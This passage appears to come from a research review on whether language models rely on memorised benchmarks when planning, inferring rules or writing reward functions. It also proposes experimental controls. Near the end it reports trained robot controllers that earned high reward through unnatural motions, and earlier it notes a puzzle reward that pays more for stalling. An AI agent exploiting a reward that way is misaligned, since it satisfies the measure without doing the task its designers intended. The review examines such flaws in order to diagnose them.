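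*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares normal and obfuscated names in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with normal names and none with obfuscated ones. This result may not be typical of stronger models, because GPT-4.1 was a weak planner even with normal names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 tasks in Blocksworld alone. With normal names, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each matched or beat every classical planner in two of the domains.

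A model can do worse after relabelling for three reasons, and only the first bears on the memorised-task confound. The model may no longer recognise the task, so it can't recall what it has read about it (lost recall). The new names may no longer convey everyday knowledge that would help with any task, such as that keys open doors (lost meaning). Or the new text may be harder to read and copy (harder text). In the vault game, for example, random letters and digits made a model lose track of what it held.

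### MiniGrid without its names

Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, tested a system called Pinductor, in which a language model infers an environment's hidden rules from recorded episodes. The agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of the grid. The model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus in the main tests, receives ten episodes, a short description and a code template. It writes a program with four parts: how an episode starts, what each action changes, what the agent sees, and what reward it gets. The system then works in a loop:

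1. It runs the program alongside the recorded episodes, keeping many guesses about the hidden state, and scores how well the predicted views match the recorded ones.
2. It shows the model the score and the worst mismatches, and the model revises the program.
3. It uses one of the best programs to plan the agent's moves, then adds the new episodes to the record and revises again.

Each guess gets a weight proportional to exp(−d ÷ 0.2), where d is the distance between its predicted view and the real one. Getting the agent's direction wrong adds 1 to d, which multiplies the weight by exp(−5), or less than 1%. This method doesn't require the true state, because it compares only views.

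With normal names, agents won 83% of episodes in a room with a wall of lava, 80% in a four-room maze and 53% in Unlock, a key-and-door task much like DoorKey. When Six and colleagues replaced the names of the environment and its objects with less informative labels, average reward fell across the five MiniGrid tasks. They take this as a sign that the model uses the meaning of names and doesn't just fit a program to the episodes.

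However, the relabelling did not hide the environment. The model's output explicitly mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of the 50 Pinductor runs and in 35 of 50 runs of POMDP Coder, an earlier method that Six and colleagues used for comparison.

Relabeling the key and the door leaves many other clues to MiniGrid in the ordinary code template. Its classes have names like `MinigridState`, and a comment mentions the "Minigrid state/observation API". Even without those words, the structure would still be distinctive, with seven actions in MiniGrid's usual order, four numbered directions, at most one carried object, and a square view in which the agent is always in the same place.

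In a separate test, Six and colleagues gave the model only actions and observations, with no description, no rewards and anonymous class names. In most runs on Unlock, the model still identified which number stood for a key, which numbers stood for locked and open doors, and which action opened the door. Given this ability, it's not surprising that the model could also identify the library the puzzle came from.

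Six and colleagues point out that a mention of MiniGrid doesn't prove that the model used recalled information. But if the model recognised MiniGrid in nearly every run, the new labels can't have removed recall altogether, and lost meaning or harder text probably explains some of the drop. The labels may still have removed some recall, because a model can recognise MiniGrid without identifying which new label stands for "lava".

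### Why did some scores rise?

POMDP Coder's scores fell less than Pinductor's after the relabelling, and rose in some environments. Six and colleagues suggest that this is because POMDP Coder sees the true hidden states after each episode, which show what every action did regardless of what the objects are called. A suggestive name can also mislead, in which case removing it helps. They add that part of the pattern may be noise, since each environment had ten runs and the error ranges were wide.

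In one of their printed examples, from a run with normal names, the program treated lava as an obstacle that the agent could not enter. The recorded states showed agents walking into it, so the model removed the restriction. The word "lava" may well have suggested the mistake, and the true states were enough to correct it. Pinductor's model has to find such mistakes from partial views, so it depends more on good initial guesses.

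### Names, descriptions and recall in a home-made environment

MiniGrid is a poor test for separating meaning from recall because the model was probably trained on its code. Six and colleagues also wrote their own partially observable version of Blocksworld, called Block, whose code the model can't have been trained on. They checked each program against all 423,360 combinations of state and action and counted it as exact only if it was right on all of them.

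| Change to the prompt | Programs requested | Exact programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36% |
| Generic class names | 20 | 55% |
| Neutral sentence in place of the description | 10 | 10% |

Generic class names did no detectable harm. They gave 55%, against 36% for the unchanged prompt in the same batch, but this isn't good evidence that they helped, because the unchanged prompt gave 56% in another batch and 88% in a third. Replacing the description did the most damage, but only three of those ten programs ran, so broken code caused much of the loss.

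Removing a task's description takes away information, not just names. The full description of the lava task, for example, states that lava fills most of one column and leaves exactly one gap. Without any description, Pinductor's average reward fell from 0.594 to 0 on that task, but only from 0.357 to 0.243 on Unlock. The no-description figures come from only three runs per task. The difference between the tasks is consistent with the model working out keys and doors from the episodes alone but never identifying lava as a hazard when the rewards were also missing.

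Six and colleagues argue that the system learns from data, not just from recall, because refinement improved it so much. Agents that used a single unrevised program won 8% of lava episodes and 5% of four-room episodes, compared with 83% and 80% for the full system. The lava result supports their argument, since only 5 of 50 unrevised programs were exact. But in the four-room task, 40 of 49 unrevised programs already had the actions, views and rewards exactly right, so most of the improvement there didn't come from correcting the rules. The model could also have written a correct first program from the ten episodes, from memory or from both.

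Block also shows what a model does when the evidence doesn't settle which rule is correct. In the ten recorded episodes, the gripper never tries to move past the end of the row, so the episodes fit a rule that it stops at the edge and a rule that it reappears at the other end equally well. After the first phase of refinement, eight of ten runs had the correct rule, that it stops. This may only mean that the model defaults to the more usual rule. If the researchers had made the gripper reappear at the other end, the same default would have made those eight runs wrong.

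### How much of a drop comes from harder text?

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains and tested it on 1,000 new problems from the same domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of them. When they replaced every name with an arbitrary symbol such as "a_0" or "p_3" in both training and testing, the rate fell to 71.4%. When they kept the names but removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, it fell to 72.2%. Removing the numbers and brackets, which carry no meaning, therefore lowered the rate about as much as replacing the names.

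The averages hide how uneven the damage was.

| Domain | Normal text | Arbitrary symbols | No step numbers or brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% |
| Other eight, average | 80.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |

Almost all of the drop in performance from arbitrary symbols comes from one domain, Maintenance, and most of the drop from the shorter format comes from Blocksworld. Each condition had a single training run, and even with normal text the Blocksworld rate went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three rounds of training, so a collapse in one domain could be an accident of training. The results show that this model is fragile, but they are weak evidence that it relied on the meaning of names in general.

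The arbitrary symbols also changed from problem to problem, so "a_0" could mean "drive" in one and "load" in the next. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of losing meaning from those of losing consistent symbols. Giving each domain one fixed set of meaningless symbols would remove the meaning while keeping the symbols consistent.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, made the text easier instead. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes. They call these environments unseen. All three games are well known, but the text format was unfamiliar to the models, which received a Sokoban board as rows of symbols such as "#_XP#".

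Chen and colleagues measured this unfamiliarity by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. Perplexity was about 164 for Sokoban boards, although a square can hold only seven symbols. Adding a sentence with the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets lowered perplexity to about 20. With that sentence, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 52.7% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 25.6% without it.

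The coordinates add no information that isn't already on the board, and the game, the rules and any memory of Sokoban are the same in both conditions, so the gain comes from making the position easier to read. The coordinates also had to be correct, because training failed when Chen and colleagues replaced them with random ones. But for the larger Qwen2.5-3B, adding the coordinates lowered the Sokoban score from 31.4% to 26.2%, though each figure comes from one run.

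Hard-to-read text also seems to affect how agents explore. Ordinary training raised the 1.5B model's success rate in a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0% because the model had settled on fewer approaches. When Chen and colleagues taught the model to describe the current board and predict the next one before reinforcement learning began, single-attempt success rose to 59.8% and success within eight attempts rose to 69.5%. So an agent can explore a "new" environment badly because it doesn't understand what is happening, even if the game is common on the web.

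### Minecraft with changed recipes

Experimenters can change a game's rules while keeping its names and format. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) altered Minecraft's crafting recipes, which made some of what GPT-4 Turbo had read about the game wrong. They compared their agent, ADAM, with VOYAGER, an earlier agent that relies more on the language model's knowledge of the game. ADAM receives its actions only as letters and learns what they do by experiment. It tries an action while holding every item it has found so far, then removes items one at a time to find out which ones the action requires.

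The table shows the average number of steps to reach each goal, with the number of successes in three trials.

| Agent | Recipes | Wooden tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOYAGER | Original | 8 (3) | 27 (3) | 113 (2) |
| VOYAGER | Changed | 95 (2) | Never | Never |
| ADAM | Original | 23 (3) | 53 (3) | 68 (3) |
| ADAM | Changed | 28 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |

VOYAGER made simple tools faster than ADAM when its knowledge of the recipes was right, and much more slowly when it was wrong. Reliance on recall would produce this result, but the game's error messages may also have misled VOYAGER. These messages list the missing ingredients when VOYAGER fails to make something. Yu and Lu left them on in the changed game and say they may not match the new recipes. ADAM could also start its experiments with any items it had already found, which would help it in either version.

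A smaller test in the same paper isolates recall better. Yu and Lu fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on Minecraft recipes and had it infer what each action needs, first with the original recipes and then with changed ones. Fine-tuning raised its successes from 23 to 27 out of 35 with the original recipes, but with the changed ones they went from 16 to 15. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all 35 cases in both versions. The numbers are small, but the design is good because if fine-tuning helps only where the learned recipes still apply, the gain came from recall.

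### New domains and newly made games

Belcamino and colleagues also tested their model on 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains left out of its training. The model and all its variants solved none of them, even though both domains are public and Qwen may have been trained on them earlier. The plans mostly had correct syntax and rarely broke the rules, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Chen and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer between games. Their Sokoban-trained model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 17.2% for the same model without that training. Both results come from narrowly trained models with under two billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about current large models.

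The invented games in *ARC-AGI-3* give better evidence about unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's high scores there show that current models can learn rules nobody has described to them, at least in short turn-based games with a clear goal to discover.

The scores measure efficiency as well as levels completed, so they are not shares of games solved. *Schema* (2026), which describes a program-writing agent for such games, gives the scoring formula. Later levels count for more, and each completed level earns credit in proportion to (h ÷ a)², where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the agent took. The credit for a level can't exceed 1.15, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. One that matches the person's action count but stops after three of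 six levels scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29%. A low score on a new game may therefore come from slow exploration rather than failure to understand the rules.

The games are also losing their novelty. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports near-ceiling results in July on the 25 public games. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after those games were public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but they acknowledge that a model might recognise a game from its appearance or from how it responds to actions. Pinductor has the same problem, and this benchmark is only a few months old. Most outside researchers can't avoid this problem by using the private games, because the foundation doesn't release them for general academic use.

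A lower score on private games than on public ones wouldn't prove that models had relied on recall either, because the private games are different by design and that difference could explain the drop. *KORGym* also rescales the scores for each game so that the best model tested gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Its averages can therefore rank models, but they can't show how far any model's score drops when a game is unfamiliar.

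### Telling lost recall from lost meaning and harder text

Applying the same relabelling to a published task and a private one of equal difficulty can separate the three explanations, which relabelling a single benchmark can't do. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Normal names | Meaningless labels | Labels with a glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published maze | 90% | 60% | Not needed |
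| Private maze | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The model has nothing specific to recall about the private maze, so the 20-point drop in its score there must come from lost meaning and harder text. A glossary that defines "k" as a key and "d" as a door restores the meaning, but the model still has to read and copy the labels. The glossary recovers 10 points, so lost meaning accounts for those 10 and harder text for the rest. On the published maze, the score drops by 30 points, and the extra 10 come from lost recall.

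This design also tests whether the labels hid the published maze. If they did, the model should do equally well on the published and private mazes when it sees only labels. If it still does better on the published one, it probably recognises that maze, and the estimate of lost recall is too low. Six and colleagues had no private version of MiniGrid for this comparison, so they could count mentions of its name but couldn't measure how much recognising it helped the model.

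The subtraction works only roughly. A score near 0% or 100% has no room to move, as GPT-4.1's zero illustrates, and a model may use a glossary better on a task it half remembers. Other designs can check one explanation at a time:

- To test for harder text, keep the names and rules and change only the presentation, as Chen and colleagues did with coordinates.
- To test for recall, change a rule and keep the names, with correct feedback and a matched task of equal difficulty. ADAM's comparison had neither.
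- Where the experimenter can fine-tune the model, teach it the published answers and see whether the gain disappears when the rule changes.

Changing the rules but keeping familiar names makes an agent's mistakes hard to interpret, because the names may mislead it. In the marked-tile maze, an agent that carries the key to the door may be recalling DoorKey or applying common sense about keys. Repeating the test with neutral labels would show how much the names affect the agent's behavior.

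### From agents to reward writers

Of these systems, Pinductor comes closest to reward design, because its program includes a reward function. But that function only predicts the reward the environment already gives. Shaping also requires deciding which steps count as progress and how much reward to give each one.

A reward writer with the complete rules also has an easier job in some ways, because it doesn't have to discover a changed recipe or guess what happens at the edge of a board. ADAM's results and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore poor guides to how it would perform. Harder text may also reduce its performance less, since it writes only one short program. Recall is still a risk, because the model was trained on the same published code whether it is planning or writing rewards. If a model can still recognise relabelled MiniGrid when modelling its rules, it can probably do so when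 writing rewards too.

Some mistakes also hurt performance more than others. In half of Pinductor's lava runs, the final program wrongly made lava impossible to enter, when entering it ends the episode. Those runs still earned 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for runs with an exact program, because both versions keep the planner away from lava. On Block, every episode with a wrong edge rule earned 0 because the planner kept trying a shortcut that didn't exist.

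When a language model writes the reward, the agent is partly protected from the model's mistakes because it learns from the real environment. A model that mistakes lava for a wall might leave out a penalty for touching it, but the agent could still learn to avoid lava by losing episodes. However, an agent trained on the familiar DoorKey reward in the marked-tile maze would have to learn the task despite a reward that encourages the wrong behavior.

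Understanding the rules also does not guarantee a good reward. Some of Claude Haiku's DoorKey rewards had reward flooding, which no test of planning or rule inference would have caught. Measuring how well models write rewards for unfamiliar tasks requires training agents on those rewards.

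## Do language models write useful rewards for new tasks?

Several studies have trained agents on rewards that language models wrote for new tasks. The agents usually learned much more from these rewards than from the tasks' own sparse rewards. But the tasks were new in different ways, and in most of the studies the model could revise its rewards after agents trained on them.

### New goals for a familiar robot

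*RF-Agent* tested two new goals for Isaac Gym's Ant, a four-legged robot, because the language models' training data might include common reward functions. The ant has to lie on its back with its feet in the air for the first goal, and run to a checkpoint, turn round and return to where it started for the second.

The method searches for rewards with a tree. Each node holds one reward function, the model's stated idea behind it, a summary of how an agent trained on it, and its score on the success measure. To pick a reward to develop further, the system starts at the root and repeatedly takes the branch with the highest value of

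(Q − Q_min) ÷ (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1) ÷ n) + v)

Q reflects the best scores in the branch. N counts visits to the parent node and n counts visits to the branch, so the square root favours branches that the search has visited less often. The last term, v, comes from the model's rating of how well the reward matches the way an expert would do the task. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks, so the search increasingly concentrates on branches that have scored well.

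The model then writes eight new rewards based on the chosen one. Two change its structure, two change its weights, and two borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. One builds on the chain of revisions that led to the chosen reward, and one must differ from the rest. Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round. Revolve, the third method in the comparison, keeps a population of rewards and recombines them.

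All three methods used GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, with a budget of 80 rewards per task. The researchers then trained fresh agents on each winning reward with five new random seeds. The table shows average scores, where 1 is complete success.

| Goal | Sparse reward | Eureka | Revolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Patrol and return | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

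The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they probably overstate how the agents performed at the end of training. Even so, the model's rewards were clearly useful. The ranking of the methods is less certain on the first goal, where RF-Agent leads Eureka by 0.09 and each method's score varied by about 0.08 between runs.

It is harder to tell whether the model relied on memory. Lying down is the better test of the two, because standard Ant rewards favour running forward and staying upright, so an exact copy would reward the wrong behaviour. But the change needed is small, because the standard Ant prompt already includes a variable for the direction in which the robot's back points (`up_vec`), and rewarding the robot for pointing its back at the ground would cover most of the goal.

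Patrol-and-return may also need less new design than it seems. The reward code reads the environment's current variables, and it needs some way to tell whether an ant halfway along the route is on its way out or back. The success measure uses `task_phase` for this. The standard Ant prompt doesn't contain that variable, and the account of the new goals doesn't include the prompts used for them, so it is unclear whether the model had access to it. It is also unclear whether the model had access to `orientation_reward`, which decides whether the ant counts as lying down. If it did, it had little left to design for that goal.

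The environment might instead have signalled the phase by moving the ant's target from the checkpoint to the start. The reward published with Isaac Gym, which increases with the ant's progress towards its target, might then have worked on both legs of the trip almost unchanged.

The search adds another complication, because each revision prompt includes the success measure and the results give only the final scores.

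Results on the ordinary Ant task provide some evidence that GPT-4o mini wasn't simply recalling the published reward. With that model and the same budget, Eureka's reward produced a running speed of 4.87 and Revolve's 5.16, compared with 6.75 for the published, hand-written reward. If GPT-4o mini could reliably reproduce the published reward, one of its 80 attempts should have matched that speed. It may still have recalled useful parts of it. The ordinary task also isn't a matched comparison for the new goals, because it is scored by speed and they are scored by success.

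### Feats that nobody had rewarded before

Eureka's pen spinning has similar limits, since most of its reward was the familiar one for turning an object to a target orientation.

*DrEureka*, a 2024 follow-up by much of the same team, extended the work from simulation to a real robot. GPT-4 wrote the reward and also set how much physical properties such as friction varied during simulated training, so that the controller would work on the real robot. The best-known result is a robot dog that balances and walks on a yoga ball.

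A real robot dog balancing on a ball is impressive evidence that the rewards are useful, since a real robot can't exploit errors in a simulator. It is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on memory. Public code contains many rewards for robot dogs, and most of them favour an upright body and penalise jerky movements. Balancing on a ball requires both an upright body and smooth movements, and the team could refine the reward with feedback from training. Without a comparison to a familiar task of equal difficulty, we can't tell how much the model had to work out for itself.

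### New puzzles, with observations to design as well

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, gave the model a larger job. Their system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a reward and also an observation function, a program that turns the simulator's raw state into the numbers the agent sees. They designed three grid puzzles and two robot tasks:

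- **Easy puzzle:** pick up a blue pyramid.
- **Medium puzzle:** pick up a yellow pyramid and put it down next to a green square.
- **Hard puzzle:** find a blue pyramid in a four-room map, pick it up, which turns it into a green ball, and put the ball next to a yellow hexagon.
- **Robot dog:** stay upright and close to the starting point despite random sideways pushes.
- **Robot arm:** follow a moving target with an average error below 2 cm.

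The prompt describes the task, the state variables and the actions. It also names the puzzle library, XLand-MiniGrid, which has been public since 2023. Claude's training data may therefore have covered the library well, although it is unlikely to have included a reward for this particular task with a pyramid, ball and hexagon.

Each search tries 30 pairs of programs, one after another. The system trains agents on each pair with three random seeds and stores the results in an archive, sorted by the number of values the agent observes and the complexity of the reward code. This keeps different kinds of design available, so the search doesn't just refine one idea. The next prompt shows Claude an earlier pair with its success rate, the best pairs so far and recent failures.

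Jaswal and colleagues also asked Claude for 30 independent pairs with no feedback, which shows what it could do without search.

| Task | Average of 30 independent attempts | Best found by search | Best pair, retrained on ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium puzzle | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Hard puzzle | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Robot dog | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Robot arm | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

On all four tasks, even the best independent attempt did far worse than the search. Both approaches tried 30 pairs, so the difference came from the feedback.

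The last column shows scores after retraining, which corrects for luck in the search. The search picks the highest of 30 noisy scores, each based on three runs, so the winning score is usually too high. That probably explains why the robot arm's score fell from 67% to 45%. The puzzle scores rose, but those agents also trained for longer the second time.

The result on the hard puzzle also varied between searches. Of five searches, one reached 76% (the figure in the table), another reached 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

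A good reward can get a bad score because the agent can't make sense of what it sees, so not all the failed first attempts should be blamed on the rewards. When LIMEN searched for a reward but left the agent with its default observations, success on the medium puzzle was 19% (the paper's analysis section gives 2%). When it searched for observations and kept the sparse reward, success was 99%. The robot arm showed the reverse, with 70% for rewards alone and 0% for observations alone. Someone who tested only rewards on the medium puzzle might have wrongly concluded that Claude couldn't write them.

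The winning rewards use familiar parts. For the hard puzzle, the agent earns 5 for picking up the pyramid, 20 for putting the ball in the right place, and smaller amounts for approaching whichever object it needs next. It loses 5 for putting the ball in the wrong place. This reward is much like a milestone reward for DoorKey, adapted to a different chain of steps. It looks like transfer to a closely related task, because both tasks require the agent to fetch something and take it somewhere.

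A high success rate doesn't guarantee a sound reward. As printed, the winning reward for the easy puzzle gives 10 for picking up the pyramid and 1 for every step the agent spends facing it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that faces the pyramid for 50 steps before picking it up earns about 45, while one that picks it up at once earns about 10. Jaswal and colleagues describe this reward as preserving the correct best policy, but waiting earns more. The agent can also see how much time has passed, so it could wait until near the end of the episode, take the pyramid and still count as successful. The retrained agents succeeded 99% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure whether they waited.

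The researchers changed the physics in the robot tests. When they doubled the force of the pushes and retrained the dog with the same programs, success fell from 50.3% to 17.8%. This shows how well one reward suits a harsher environment. The researchers didn't ask Claude to write a new reward for that environment, so the test doesn't show whether it could have written a better one.

### Mazes whose rules the model has to discover

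In the experiments so far, the model knew the goal. Triantafyllidis and colleagues withheld it, along with any rule the agent had not yet uncovered. They built four environments with layouts that change from episode to episode:

- **Locked room:** six rooms, one of them locked with a chest inside. The matching key lies somewhere outside it.
- **Dark corridor:** a cross-shaped maze in which a locked door, a fire and an enemy block the way to a chest. The key, bucket and sword that remove them lie at the ends of the other three arms.
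- **Medusa's Revenge:** a two-chamber maze with a key, a locked door and a rotating guardian that fires a deadly ray. The agent needs a mirror to defeat the guardian and reach the true chest. Opening a decoy chest near the start ends the episode.
- **Robot buttons:** a robot arm presses a visible button, which opens a cover and reveals a second button to press.

The first two mazes are variants of public MiniGrid tasks, the robot task is a variant of one from Meta-World, and Medusa's Revenge is new. Each maze has one version in which the agent knows the positions of important objects from the start and one in which it has to discover them. The robot task has only the second version because no sensor could see through the cover.

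The system, called WATERFALL, works in a loop:

1. A vision language model (GPT-5.2 for Medusa's Revenge and GPT-5.4 for the others) receives images of the environment and a description of the agent's observations and actions. It writes ten rewards, each in the style of a different "persona", some more cautious and some keener on exploration.
2. Agents train on each usable reward, with ten random seeds in the mazes and five in the robot task.
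3. The model compares images of the agents' behaviour, two rewards at a time. The pairings follow a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, where candidates mostly meet others with similar results.
4. For each reward, the model decides whether to keep training, give up, revise the code or stop because the task looks solved.

WATERFALL's loop doesn't use the success measure, so it can't tune its rewards to that measure as RF-Agent and LIMEN can. The model has to infer what success would look like, and it presumably treats a chest as worth reaching because chests usually are in games. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the model's judgements depend on this kind of prior knowledge.

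The researchers compared WATERFALL with four other reward-writing methods: Eureka, Text2Reward, L2R and CAR-VLM. L2R turns instructions into reward settings, and CAR-VLM writes reward code from pictures of the start and the goal. They also compared it with agents trained on the sparse reward, with or without a bonus for exploring. The rival methods received their usual information, so Eureka was told the goal and saw success rates. For each rival reward-writing method, the researchers also plotted the reward with the highest true success, an advantage WATERFALL didn't have.

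WATERFALL did best overall when the agent had to discover the task, although L2R learned faster in the locked room. Several other methods improved when the important objects were visible from the start, which fits the idea that the main difficulty was finding out what the task involved.

### Why did the first rewards fail?

When the researchers trained agents on WATERFALL's ten original rewards without revising them, none completed the version of Medusa's Revenge with a hidden second chamber. The full system started from the same ten rewards, and two of its rewards produced agents that completed the task within 10 million steps. The system could revise the rewards only once before then, at 1 million steps, so a single round of revision seems to have been enough.

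This result mostly shows that feedback is valuable when the first prompt leaves out something essential. The model didn't know the goal when it wrote the first ten rewards, and it couldn't have mentioned a mirror that the agent had not yet found. The failure of those rewards is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do in one attempt with the complete rules.

Feedback from images can also mislead. When the researchers removed the tournament and let each reward develop separately, the system wrongly reported the task as solved after 1 million steps. A version that judged all ten rewards together made the same mistake at 20 million steps. Comparing two rewards at a time worked better. In one test, with three episodes per reward, the model picked the more successful reward in 169 of 180 comparisons.

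The researchers used the success measure to check all eleven of the full system's decisions to stop in the main runs. A reward passed if at least 80% of its training runs completed the task in half or more of their last 1,000 episodes. Ten of the eleven passed. The exception was the dark corridor with everything visible, where only six of ten runs met the standard. This is good support for the judge, although 50% completion is a modest standard, and the audit covers only the times when the system chose to stop, so it doesn't show whether the system rejected good rewards.

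### Did WATERFALL remove memory?

To reduce the model's reliance on remembered tasks, Triantafyllidis and colleagues changed the layouts and rules, removed MiniGrid's mission text, hid the meanings of object codes and called the environment `RLEnvironment`. These measures make recall harder but don't rule it out. The experiments don't compare the altered mazes with the public originals, or the neutral names with the usual ones, so they can't show how much memory would have helped without these changes or how much it still helped.

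The model will probably recognize the locked-room maze at least partly, because the maze keeps seven MiniGrid-style actions and a 7-by-7 view that gives each square's type, colour and state. With similar clues, the model in Pinductor mentioned MiniGrid in almost every run, even after researchers had relabelled the objects. The model here also receives pictures, which may add to the clues because they have to be clear enough for it to detect when a door opens.

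Of the maze results, those on Medusa's Revenge are the hardest to explain by recall of a benchmark, because that maze was made for the study. General knowledge still helps, though. Unlocking the door reveals to the model that a hidden variable records whether the agent has the mirror, and anyone who knows the Greek myth could guess what the mirror is for. The maze therefore tests common sense more than the ability to work out an arbitrary rule.

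### A task the agent hasn't seen but the language model has

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an "unseen" task could easily be new to the agent but not to the language model. GPT-4o divides a robot-arm task into subtasks and names each one with a verb and a noun, such as "Grasp object". In the same reply, it writes code that identifies the robot's current subtask and calculates progress on the whole task.

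That progress value is the potential in potential-based shaping, with a bonus for success. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, but the formula as printed doesn't set it to zero. This may do little harm here, because progress should be highest when the task is complete.

The agent also receives the name of its current subtask, which a separate network converts into numbers. Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed verb-and-noun wording for these names partly to help a trained agent generalise. If the agent has learned to "move to" a drawer handle, the same phrase might help it move to a window handle.

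If the agent trains on Meta-World's drawer tasks and is then tested on one of the window tasks, that task is new to the agent. It may not be new to GPT-4o, which still writes the plan, because Meta-World's code had been public for about four years when GPT-4o came out. A good score would show that the agent had learned something general, but not that GPT-4o could plan or write a reward for an unfamiliar task.

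The paper's main results show that a reward can work without any search. On two difficult tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, agents using a progress function from a single GPT-4o reply came close to 100% success, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. However, both benchmarks are public, so the tasks may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What was new | What the model was told | Feedback on its rewards | Main result |
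|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RF-Agent* | Two goals for a known robot | The goal; access to scoring variables unclear | Success measure, up to 80 rewards | Scores of 0.73 and 0.82, against 0.12 and 0.05 with sparse reward |
| Eureka's pen spinning | A new motion for a known hand | The goal and the hand's variables | Success measure | A simulated hand spins a pen repeatedly |
| *DrEureka* | A new feat for a known kind of robot | The goal and the robot's variables | Results of simulated training | A real robot dog walks on a yoga ball |
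| Jaswal and colleagues | Five tasks in public simulators | The task, variables and actions | Success measure, 30 attempts | 45% to 99% success after retraining |
| Triantafyllidis and colleagues | Three altered tasks and one new maze | Observations, actions and images, but no goal | The model's own judgement of images | Ten of eleven stop decisions passed the audit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing certain to be new to the language model | The task and its variables | None | Near 100% success on two difficult public tasks |

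The studies all found that language models can help agents learn tasks that probably have no ready-made reward. The clearest figures come from RF-Agent and LIMEN, where agents given only the sparse reward failed nearly every task.

Their results also show that feedback matters a great deal. LIMEN's independent attempts and WATERFALL's first ten rewards mostly or entirely failed, and revision produced much better ones. By contrast, one-shot rewards have worked well on some public tasks, including those of Zhang and colleagues and those that Claude Opus 5 wrote for the 8-by-8 DoorKey maze. We would expect this difference between public and new tasks if models relied on memory. But WATERFALL withheld the goal, and LIMEN's first attempts could fail because of bad observations, so the difference may have nothing to do with memory.

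None of the studies compared a new task with a familiar one of equal difficulty, and none trained agents on a hand-written reward for its new tasks.

RF-Agent also omits a simpler result, the scores of the first rewards for its two Ant goals. Its search tree stores every reward with its score, including those the model wrote before it received any feedback. Publishing these early scores with the prompts would show how much the model contributed before the search began to help.

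## How much can a result on a new task prove?

Suppose a language model writes one-shot rewards for both the marked-tile maze and the ordinary version, and agents train with each reward, a comparison that these studies left out. If the marked-tile rewards work, that is evidence that the model can do more than reproduce rewards it has read, at least for this rule and this prompt. It would not show how the model did it or whether it could do the same for a different rule.

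Failure supports a weaker conclusion than success, because a low score alone doesn't show which step failed. The language model may have misunderstood the rule or turned it into an unsuitable reward, or the agent may not have learned from the reward in the time allowed.

Someone should watch the agent even when it scores high. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares reward-writing methods on robot benchmarks, and two of its researchers rated videos of the trained robots. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-scripted controller earned about as much by rocking in place. One advantage of mazes for this test is that reaching the goal square is harder to fake.

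### A control for each rival explanation

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The old reward still works on the new task | Train agents on the published reward, unchanged | They learn about as well as with the model's reward |
| The search found the reward, with little help from the model's knowledge | Run a reward search with no language model, on an equal budget | It finds a reward that works about as well |
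| The agent can't learn the task, whatever the reward | Train agents on a hand-written reward | They fail too |
| The model has met the task, or the names give it away | Give the model the task's name, variables and actions, but no rules | It still writes a reward that fits the new rule |
| A recent model saw the task after publication | Test an older model, trained before publication | The newer model's lead is larger on this task than on a private one of equal difficulty |

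**The published reward.** For the marked-tile maze, this means training agents on the familiar potential and on the milestone bonuses published for DoorKey. Measuring how closely the model's reward resembles a published one can't replace this training. *A Bird's-Eye View* measured that resemblance with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the rewards from three of the four methods it measured were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, which the model had not been shown, while random rewards were 0.65 away. The model could have produced rewards this close without recalling the benchmark's, and closeness hardly predicted how well the trained agents scored (a rank correlation of −0.08).

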